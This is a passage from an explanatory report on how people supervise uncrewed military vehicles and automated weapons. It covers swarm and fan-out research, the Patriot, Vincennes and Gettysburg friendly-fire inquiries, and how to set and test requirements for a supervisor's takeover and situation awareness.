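The version that recommended changes to the schedule did worst in the busier session. Participants who used it kept trying to fix busy periods far ahead, often by asking for later deadlines, and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these participants couldn't effectively control even the four aircraft they had. A warning about next hour's workload may therefore not help a supervisor who is already short of time.

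People who managed by exception did not use the veto button much. They correctly cancelled 13 automatic actions, five with the button and eight by removing the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants understood the situation well. Changing the plan may also have been safer, since someone who does so as soon as the orders change doesn't have to remember to veto the attack later.

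Sometimes they failed to do either, and an aircraft attacked a target that the orders no longer included. The 2005 report's summary says that management by exception led to more of these mistakes and calls the targets friendly. But participants made only eight of these mistakes across all four versions, and the differences between versions were not significant (p = 0.878). Those who fired by hand from the basic table made the most. The experiment therefore does not show that automatic firing with a veto leads to more wrongful attacks than firing by hand.

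The overwhelmed participant who left an aircraft circling kept two others close to their planned routes. Another tried to manage all four, missed targets with each, and improved dramatically after giving up on one. Giving up on one vehicle can therefore be sensible, but leaving it circling near a target is a poor way to do it. A supervisor could set a boat aside more safely with a command that puts it in a fallback state and keeps a reminder on the screen.

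### Exception or consent

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared management by consent with management by exception in 2002. Their participants searched for targets with simulated remotely operated vehicles, using decision aids of varying quality. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under management by exception or manual control.

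Mitchell and colleagues were surprised that their results pointed the opposite way from the earlier experiment's. They treated their recommending version as the closest match to management by consent, but it only gave advice about the schedule, whereas a system managed by consent prepares an attack and waits for approval. They had left out that level because they thought it too similar to the levels on either side. Nobody in their experiment managed by consent, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

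The advantage of consent probably depends on how many requests the supervisor receives. She can consider each one properly if a few vehicles send requests occasionally, but not if eight boats each send one every two minutes. A designer could combine the two arrangements by requiring consent for the few actions that could kill someone and using management by exception for changes of route.

### Watching fifteen aircraft, controlling three

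A fan-out figure is of little use unless the task is specified. Porat and colleagues studied experienced military operators of uncrewed aircraft. In their first study, five operators with four to seven years' experience only had to monitor the aircraft's health, such as engine and communications link readings. The researchers concluded that one person could efficiently monitor up to 15 aircraft, but could control the missions and cameras of only three.

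At first, operators checked the readings of five aircraft against a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking each aircraft took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 on average. A new display then showed all the aircraft on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. Checking an aircraft now took two minutes, and operators detected most faults early, after five seconds on average. They did equally well with ten aircraft. However, the display did not help them find the cause of a fault, which a supervisor must know to fix it.

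Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, likewise consider it impractical to set one limit for all swarms, because it varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. *FleetScape* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many drones a person can control. It also notes that many interfaces divide information among camera feeds, data panels and maps, which makes it hard to understand the fleet as a whole.

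### A hundred robots in a mock town

The largest trials were part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time directed more than 100 small drones and ground robots. The robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, civilians and explosive devices. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

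A person could not supervise that many robots one at a time. If each interaction took 30 seconds, each of 100 robots would have to operate unattended for almost 50 minutes, but a typical small drone's battery lasts only about 20 minutes. The commander instead gave orders to groups. The commander could select a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software chose suitable robots nearby. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. If each order directed ten robots, the commander would have ten groups to supervise, and each would have to operate unattended for only four and a half minutes.

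Adams and colleagues used body sensors and a model of visual demands to estimate the commanders' workload, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates showed overload. Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that overload typically lasted three to five minutes at a time, in stressful situations such as a day when high winds caused trouble with the drones. Three minutes is as long as nine of boat 3's veto windows, so even if overload is rare, it could still coincide with the moments that matter most to a supervisor with a veto.

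The trial is impressive evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots in the field, but it is less informative about management by exception. Both commanders belonged to the team that had built the system, and they gave orders rather than judging actions the robots had chosen. The tags were easy for the robots' cameras to recognise, so the commanders had less reason to doubt a classification than the supervisor of boat 3 does. The workload estimates show how hard the commanders were working, not how much they knew about each robot.

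A single operator may also need support from other staff. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. Its swarm operator could ask a "swarm health engineer" to investigate errors or take command of individual robots, so a second person handled many of the exceptions. A force that copied this arrangement but counted only the operator would underestimate how many people it needed.

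### When vehicles differ

Fan-out assumes identical vehicles, but real groups are often mixed. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) presents a computer model of one person and a queue of vehicles. In the model, vehicles waited longer when the time the person needed for each problem varied by more than 40%.

If every problem takes the supervisor 80 seconds, a boat that needs help while she is busy waits an average of 40 seconds for her to finish the current problem. If half of the problems take 20 seconds and half take 140, the average problem still takes 80 seconds, but the average wait rises to 62.5 seconds. A new problem is more likely to arrive during one of the long ones because they last longer.

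Adding drones to the patrol could create this kind of variation. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when monitoring a simulated drone than when monitoring a car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the car. Participants watched one vehicle at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how switching between the two would affect them.

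### When vehicles need help together

The most dangerous assumption in a military setting is that vehicles have problems independently of each other. If each of four boats needs help for 80 seconds in every 680, and their problems are unrelated, all four will need help at once only about 0.02% of the time, but an enemy who jams their satellite signals can make this happen at any time.

If all four boats need 80 seconds each, the second boat waits 80 seconds for the supervisor, the third 160 and the fourth 240. With eight boats, which is within the fan-out of 8.5, the last waits more than nine minutes. If all eight stop automatically and the tide would carry each onto rocks in 400 seconds, as it would boat 1, she can deal with five in time and the other three run aground. The number of boats she can deal with in a shared failure is therefore the time the fallback state stays safe divided by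 the interaction time. Neglect time doesn't affect this number, because the boats didn't stop for lack of attention.

Jamming is one of several causes that can affect many vehicles at once. Bad weather affects every boat in the area, as the wind did in the OFFSET exercise. Boats with the same software will make the same mistake about the same kind of pilot boat. Vehicles can also get in each other's way. DARPA deliberately kept the OFFSET launch area small, and *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that this made it hard to launch all the vehicles at once.

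If an enemy sent several fast boats towards the patrol line together, all four patrol boats might announce an interception at the same time. Under the veto form, the supervisor would then have five seconds to consider each. Software could run only one veto window at a time while the other boats held their positions. But in a real attack, the fourth boat would then start its interception a minute later than the first, so the designer would have to weigh that delay against the risk of four unexamined decisions.

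There is little direct experimental evidence on shared failures. In the simulation with four strike aircraft, unexpected events in the quieter session came one at a time, about three minutes apart. In the busier session, two or three sometimes came within a minute. Queues accounted for 11% of all waiting in the busier session, up from 5% in the quieter one, and participants became overwhelmed only in the busier session. But that session also had almost twice as many events, so the experiment can't separate the effects of their timing and number. Nehme's model treats related problems separately from independent ones, which makes it better suited to this question than a single fan-out figure.

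When several vehicles have problems with the same cause, one remedy sometimes works for all of them. If all eight boats are in open water, one order to stop could deal with them all in 80 seconds. If one is in a ferry lane and another is near rocks, the supervisor has to treat those two separately. An order to the whole group would also need a link that the enemy has not jammed.

### Calling in a colleague

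A second supervisor could take over some of the boats. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one person with the same number of vehicles, except when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because the effort of coordinating then outweighed the benefit of extra help. The same might be true of eight jammed boats on neighbouring patrol lines, unless the supervisors had already agreed who would take which boats.

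The colleague also has to cope with a sudden increase in the number of vehicles. Hunt et al. tested this with 34 people online, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour. In the second of two experiments, accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight or more from one clip to the next, and improved slightly when the number fell by eight or more. Changes of two made little difference to accuracy, although people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change.

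The task was much simpler than supervising boats, and software could report a missing drone without human help. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who goes from four boats to twelve will do worse at first than someone who has had twelve all along. Handing over boats one or two at a time would be easier on the receiving supervisor, but during a jamming attack the last boats would have to wait. The first supervisor should therefore hand over the boats with the least time left first, although she may not know which those are without their satellite positions.

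## Accidents with supervised military systems

The fullest public record of an automated weapon destroying the wrong targets concerns Patriot, the American air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry examined the first loss, and the US military investigated the first and second. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, then reviewed both losses for the US Army.

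In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two modes for operating the Patriot system: semi-automatic, which is management by consent, and automatic, which is management by exception. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode.

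That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war overconfident. It kept relying on automatic mode while it cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003 when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence,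 as their rules allowed.

The board found eight contributory factors, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of fault | What the board found |
| --- | --- |
| Classification | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. A Tornado starting its descent met them. |
| Identification | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. |
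| Training | Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. |
| Command | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. Planners had not taken Patriot positions into account when they set the return procedures. |

The sequence failed silently at the first step, detection, because the system did not register that the classification was doubtful. The crew noticed the symbol in time, but then had to work out what else the track could be with a poor radio connection and incomplete codes. A missing IFF reply could mean an enemy, a broken transponder or the wrong codes, and they had no quick way to tell which.

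A fully alert crew with the same display and rules might well have fired too, so the out-of-the-loop problem explains only part of this accident. Training probably mattered more. The crew had learned to fire without waiting, but the board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would have led the computer to reclassify it.

The published accounts leave some doubt about the control mode. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's use of automatic mode. In the summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

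### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any engagement. They had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

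The director noticed the alert and apparently chose to hold fire for the moment, so this takeover failed at the sixth step, acting. He unintentionally ordered a launch, because under the safety measure an order that normally only prepared a launcher had become the order to fire. This was mode confusion. As in the Nogales crash, the person using a control had overlooked a setting that changed its effect. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented this, but crews might then have been too slow to engage a real ballistic missile.

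The crew had one more chance to intervene, because a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

US Central Command instead concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If so, better identification might have saved White, but if Hawley is right that the track was not an aircraft, even a perfect IFF system would have had no aircraft to identify.

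### Training and later changes

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

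The British board had described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. Hawley's complaint is about what the training consisted of, so it does not really contradict the board. Crews qualified by carrying out set drills and seldom had to deal with ambiguous tracks or question the computer. They also moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley argues that with a crew like this at the controls, the system is fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has full authority to intervene.

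Hawley says that he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything. The Army did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also added oversight of engagement decisions. But training did not get much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the test script.

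Immediately after the second loss, the Air Force made a more drastic change, withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. This replaced management by exception with management by consent. It protected friendly aircraft but made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which might arrive before approval did. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the change's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

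The British reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but without such a warning they did not know that theirs had failed and so could not use it.

Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, or two out of 11. The other nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. It is also a rate per engagement, not per friendly aircraft. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights.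 When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the shots.

### The Vincennes

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's combat system correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a descending fighter.

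The ship detected Flight 655, but the crew failed to build a correct picture from good data. The investigators blamed stress and the expectation of an attack, although they also wanted the ship's large displays to show altitude, which the crew had to read from smaller screens. The crew had been busy, and the captain decided to fire rather than letting the system act by default, so human control of the decision did not prevent the error. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted their computer too much, this crew might have avoided shooting down Flight 655 by trusting theirs more.

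### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first aircraft after its crew had ejected. The other passed within one or two plane lengths of the second aircraft. A year later the Navy released a 152-page investigation with large parts blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation.

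The ship's captain decided to shoot, believing the aircraft were anti-ship missiles. In this case, people were supervising other people by exception. Shukla (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the carrier's group worked by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their commander's intentions unless he overrules them. The captain was thus in the position of boat 3, and the group's battle watch captain in that of its supervisor.

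Equipment problems had been building up for weeks. The ship kept losing Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. In the week before the accident its IFF failed about 11 times a day, and Shukla counts five more failures and resets in the last five hours that nobody reported to superiors. The watchstanders on duty did not know that the IFF was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so a missing IFF reply looked like evidence of an enemy, as it had in Kuwait 21 years earlier.

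The ship had limited its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement because a helicopter was landing on it. The radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar too. In Shukla's timeline, the ship detected two tracks at 23:23 GMT, announced an engagement by radio and fired at 23:24, and fired again about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts the launches a minute or two later, but on either account the captain had very little time.

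The sequence failed for the captain at the steps of noticing the problem and rebuilding awareness. People on board had logged the IFF faults, but the warning did not reach those who needed it. The investigators found that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They still judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025) because the ship as a whole had enough information to show that the decision was wrong.

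The battle watch captain, one level up, had almost no chance to veto the first launch, because the radio announcement came as the missile was leaving the ship and no time was set aside for an objection. A cease-fire order could still have prevented the second launch, but the captain had only about 40 seconds to give it, as long as the supervisor of boat 1 needed to reach a decision. One of the aircrew called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

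Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose networks are all working, and that known faults call for tighter control. The accident supports his argument. Under command by negation, a superior's silence counts as agreement, but it means little if the superior lacks the information to object.

The out-of-the-loop problem describes the captain's situation poorly. He and his crew had been busy defending the group for hours and had too much to follow. They do seem to have relied too heavily on the ship's technology, which is one of the investigation's criticisms. But even an attentive crew could have made a mistake if nobody had told them that the IFF was down. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes too little training together, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The cruiser had operated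 with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. It has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system the Gettysburg shares with many other warships. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, so replacing the captain, who made the final error, would not have fixed it.

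### Uncrewed boats in tests

Accidents with autonomous boats are closer to the example of the patrol boats, but much less is known about them. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In a test some weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and was rescued.

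Reuters had videos of the collision. Its sources blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. This evidence does not establish where the takeover failed. In the collision, the moving boat may not have detected the stalled one, or its operators may have received a warning too late to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need the boats' logs and the times of every alert and command.

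Even so, the collision shows that a stopped boat can become an obstacle. The towing accident raises a different problem, because people near an uncrewed boat need to know whether it can still act on a command. A supervisor ashore may assume a boat under tow is switched off when its software still controls the engine.

### The interventions nobody reports

Inquiries follow losses, so they rarely cover the occasions when a supervisor intervened in time. The Register (2004) reported an apparent case of timely intervention from the Iraq war, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the account is accurate, the person who intervened was not part of the crew. No inquiry seems to have established what he knew that the crew didn't, although the answer could have been as useful as the findings on the Tornado.

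An invented example shows how much the cases missing from accident reports matter. Suppose supervisors receive 1,000 alerts and have lost track of the situation in half of them. They avoid an accident in 490 of those 500 cases and in 498 of the other 500. Of the 12 accidents, 10 (83%) involve lost awareness. Someone who read only the accident reports could calculate that 83%, but not that 98% of the lapses ended well or that a lapse made an accident five times as likely, because both figures depend on the successes.

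The reports are also weak evidence about awareness. Researchers can stop a simulation and ask people what they know, but accident investigators work from recordings and interviews, and they already know how the accident ended. They may infer that a captain had lost awareness because he made the wrong decision, and then explain the decision by his loss of awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection in 2004 to explanations based on complacency and lost situation awareness. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure both separately from performance. That is true in experiments, but nobody took such measurements on the Gettysburg before it fired its missiles.

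Secrecy removes more of the evidence. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that in July 2003 the US Army was still withholding details of what caused three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four investigations the Navy released on the same day. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how their weapons identify targets, but they could still count their supervisors' vetoes, aborted engagements and late interventions, and publish the totals without describing the weapons. NASA has collected similar information for civil aviation since 1976, through confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and controllers. The reports are voluntary, so they cannot give exact rates either, but they include cases in which someone caught the mistake in time.

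## Requirements for the interface and how to test them

Before a system enters service, armed forces can test whether a supervisor can take over in time, if someone has first written down what the supervisor must be able to do and how quickly. Official documents describe what the supervisor must be able to do in general terms and mostly leave the time limits to the designer.

### What official documents require

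The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets by themselves but let an operator step in. It requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions.

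The first requirement is quite specific. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a display that met it would have shown the tactical director that the computer would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The second requirement is much looser, because a designer could claim to meet it by putting the word "AUTO" in a corner of the screen.

The directive requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed, but it does not specify a number of seconds. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no takeover times, no limit on false alarms and no measure of situation awareness, although it makes a senior Pentagon official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds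 for risk and reliability.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment. Supervised weapons are exempt from both reviews if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and engage equipment, not people. The reason is that a ship without its defensive gun is also in danger. These weapons must still meet the general rules on interfaces and testing. The exemption makes that ordinary testing more important for them, and they also have the shortest veto windows.

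The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't cover an unarmed patrol boat that ran into a ferry. It's less clear whether it covers software that picks targets for other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the rules should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

The directive may soon change. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. That deadline passed in early September with no news coverage of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A defence bill in the Senate would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For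 Debate*. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks, without defining them.

MIL-STD-1472, the American standard for human engineering, is far more detailed. Intertek Inform's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020) lists the current edition at 456 pages. Its editions give figures for things like letter size, control spacing and the loudness of warnings, which designers can look up because hands, eyes and ears vary within known limits. The time a supervisor needs to understand boat 3's contact after three quiet hours depends on the boat, the display and the harbour, so no one can look it up.

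The 1996 edition, in PPI's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* (1996), required displays and controls to be no more complex than operators could handle in the expected conditions, given their reaction time. The foreword to the 1999 edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472F Human Engineering*, left problems that the standard did not cover to human-engineering specialists. Revision H has replaced both editions, but the 1996 limit on complexity is still a good principle for a twenty-second window. Applying it requires testing what a supervisor can take in during that time.

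The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It works mainly through governance. Defence organisations name senior people responsible for AI, and each project assesses its risks and collects evidence that the system is dependable. This makes clear who is accountable for a poor interface, but each project still has to work out the requirements for a good one.

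STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of control, from receiving an aircraft's sensor data indirectly to flying it through launch and recovery. The standard is meant to help one country's control station work with another's aircraft, not to ensure that the operator understands what the aircraft is doing. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems*, a 2012 report from NATO's research organisation, is closer to the supervisor's problem, but it describes research and prototypes and does not set rules.

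### Testable requirements for each step

A designer can turn these general demands into requirements by working through the steps of a takeover. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that each measure matters for supervisors.

| Step | Requirement | Measure | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | The system reports failures while there is still time to act | Share of planted failures reported, and delay from onset | Fair: silent failures affect takeover time in driving simulators |
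| Alert | Alarms are real often enough for the supervisor to act on them | Share of alerts that are real, at the patrol's own rate of anomalies | Good that false alarms do harm, but no agreed minimum |
| Notice | The supervisor turns to the right vehicle, even from other work | Seconds from the alert to opening that vehicle's view | Fair: good for sound and vibration, but from short sessions |
| Rebuild awareness | She knows what has changed | Seconds until she correctly states what changed | Fair: simple lists help, fuller histories often don't |
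| Rebuild awareness | She knows what the system will do if she does nothing | Share of supervisors who correctly name the current mode and next action | Fair: accidents and studies of airline pilots |
| Decide | She stops wrong actions and allows right ones | Share of wrong actions stopped, and share of right ones allowed | Fair: mostly students, with systems that were often wrong |
| Act | Her first command does what she intended | Share of first commands that are correct, and seconds to enter them | Weak: mainly accidents |
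| Take effect | The vehicle responds in time | Seconds from command to response, over the worst expected link | Strong: engineers can measure it directly |
| Fallback | The vehicle stays safe while it waits | Minutes of safety, compared with the slowest takeovers | Weak: calculations and few tests |
| All steps | The right action takes effect within the time budget | Share of takeovers that succeed | Good for drivers, weak for military supervisors |

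The research helps a designer choose what to measure, but it does not supply the pass marks. For example, "transparent feedback on system status" could become a requirement that, in the last hour of an eight-hour watch, 95% of trained supervisors can state within five seconds what each boat will do next if the supervisor does not intervene. The 95% threshold reflects a decision about acceptable risk, and it should be higher for a boat that can fire on a contact than for one that can only photograph it.

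The test conditions matter as much as the number. A supervisor who has just studied all four boats may name every mode correctly but may get one wrong after three quiet hours. If the requirement does not state how long supervisors must have been on watch before the test, a manufacturer could meet it by testing people in their first ten minutes.

### Measuring situation awareness

Asking supervisors what has changed and what will happen next tests their awareness. The best-known method for this is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she introduced in the late 1980s. Researchers list what a person needs to know for each goal of the job. Then they freeze a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions from that list. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation when it froze. Smith and colleagues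 used the same procedure when they tested physiological sensors.

The supervisor of the boats might be asked how many vessels are within a mile of boat 3 (perception), which of them is most likely a pilot's launch (comprehension), and where that vessel will be in two minutes (projection). Unlike reaction times, her answers show which level of awareness failed. They are also better evidence of her awareness than her own rating of it.

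The first of critics' three main complaints is that freezing a task disturbs it and prompts people to pay attention to whatever the questions were about. Endsley tested this with fighter pilots and reported in 1995 that up to three freezes in a 15-minute trial did not change how well they flew. But a 15-minute air battle holds a pilot's attention anyway. On a quiet watch, a freeze may stand out more than anything else that happens, and a supervisor who expects another will start studying the map. Freezing every two minutes, as in the sensor experiment, would remove the monotony that a test of long watches is meant to study.

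The second complaint is that blanking the screens tests memory. Francis Durso and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that an air traffic controller may be well aware of a situation without memorising it, if she knows where to find each fact. Their alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the displays on and times the answers. SPAM matches the control room in that boat 3's supervisor will have her display in front of her when she decides. But the questions are an extra task, and a busy person may put off answering them. Endsley's later review of studies that used the two methods favoured SAGAT, but she developed SAGAT and so is not a neutral judge.

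The third is that whoever writes the questions decides what counts as awareness. If no question covers the tide, a supervisor could get full marks without noticing that the tide is carrying boat 1 onto the rocks. Experienced boat handlers should help write the questions, and the testers should check whether people with high scores also make better decisions. If they don't, the questions are probably about the wrong things.

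Testers could limit the first problem by freezing each watch only once. They could freeze some watches just before an alert and others 10, 20 or 40 seconds after it. With 15 supervisors in each of the four groups, this takes 60 watches. Comparing the groups would show how quickly awareness returns and whether a typical supervisor understands the contact before boat 3's veto window closes. The testers would still need separate watches without a freeze to time complete takeovers, because a freeze stops the supervisor from finishing one.

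### Designing the test

Participants should have completed the same training as real supervisors. Students don't know the job and developers know the software too well to stand in for them, even though students are cheaper and developers are easier to find. The directive's phrase "trained operators" supports this choice, as do its demands for realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts. For the patrol boats, those demands would mean jamming, false satellite signals and hostile boats that look like fishing vessels.

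The test watch should be as long and as quiet as a real one, with the same second screen, reports to write and colleagues in the room. If shifts last eight hours, some failures should occur in the eighth hour. The link should have its real delays and dropouts.

Failures in the test have to be rare and unannounced. People do better once they have seen one, so each person gives only one clean measurement, which makes the test expensive. Later failures are worth recording, but separately. Some watches should contain no failure, so that a supervisor who has seen none by the seventh hour can't conclude that one is due.

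Some of the test failures must trigger no alert. Testers could make boat 2's rudder drift slowly while the autopilot compensates, or feed boat 1 a false position that appears valid on all its displays. They must measure how long the supervisor takes to notice from the onset of the fault, because there is no alert to measure from. Many supervisors may never notice, and testers should record that as a result rather than discard the watch as incomplete.

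The test also needs actions that the supervisor ought to allow. If every interception that boat 3 announced were a mistake, a supervisor who vetoed everything would get a perfect score. Even if only half were mistakes, the supervisor would be far more suspicious than on a real patrol. Most announcements should therefore be correct, which again increases the hours of testing needed for each useful measurement.

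Testers can find out whether slow takeovers come from the long watch or from the display by presenting the same failures to supervisors who have just been actively working with the boats. If both groups are slow, the display or the training is probably at fault. If only the supervisors on a long watch are slow, shortening the watch or giving them more to do may help more than a new display.

A successful test applies only to the software that the supervisors used. The directive requires new tests when the software changes, along with monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use. An update that makes boat 3 treat slower contacts as threats may pass every technical test and still surprise a supervisor who learned the old behaviour, so she needs to be part of the retest.

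It is unclear how well projects keep up such monitoring. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the auditors checked them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than the directive. Even so, an official who doesn't know whether a system will be monitored has probably not budgeted for it.

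### Why the slowest responses matter

Test reports often give an average time, which can hide failures. Suppose boat 1's time budget is 58 seconds. With display A, takeovers last 40 seconds on average, but one in ten exceeds the budget. With display B, the average is 45 seconds and one in a hundred exceeds it. A reader who saw only the averages would prefer A, even though it would lose ten times as many boats.

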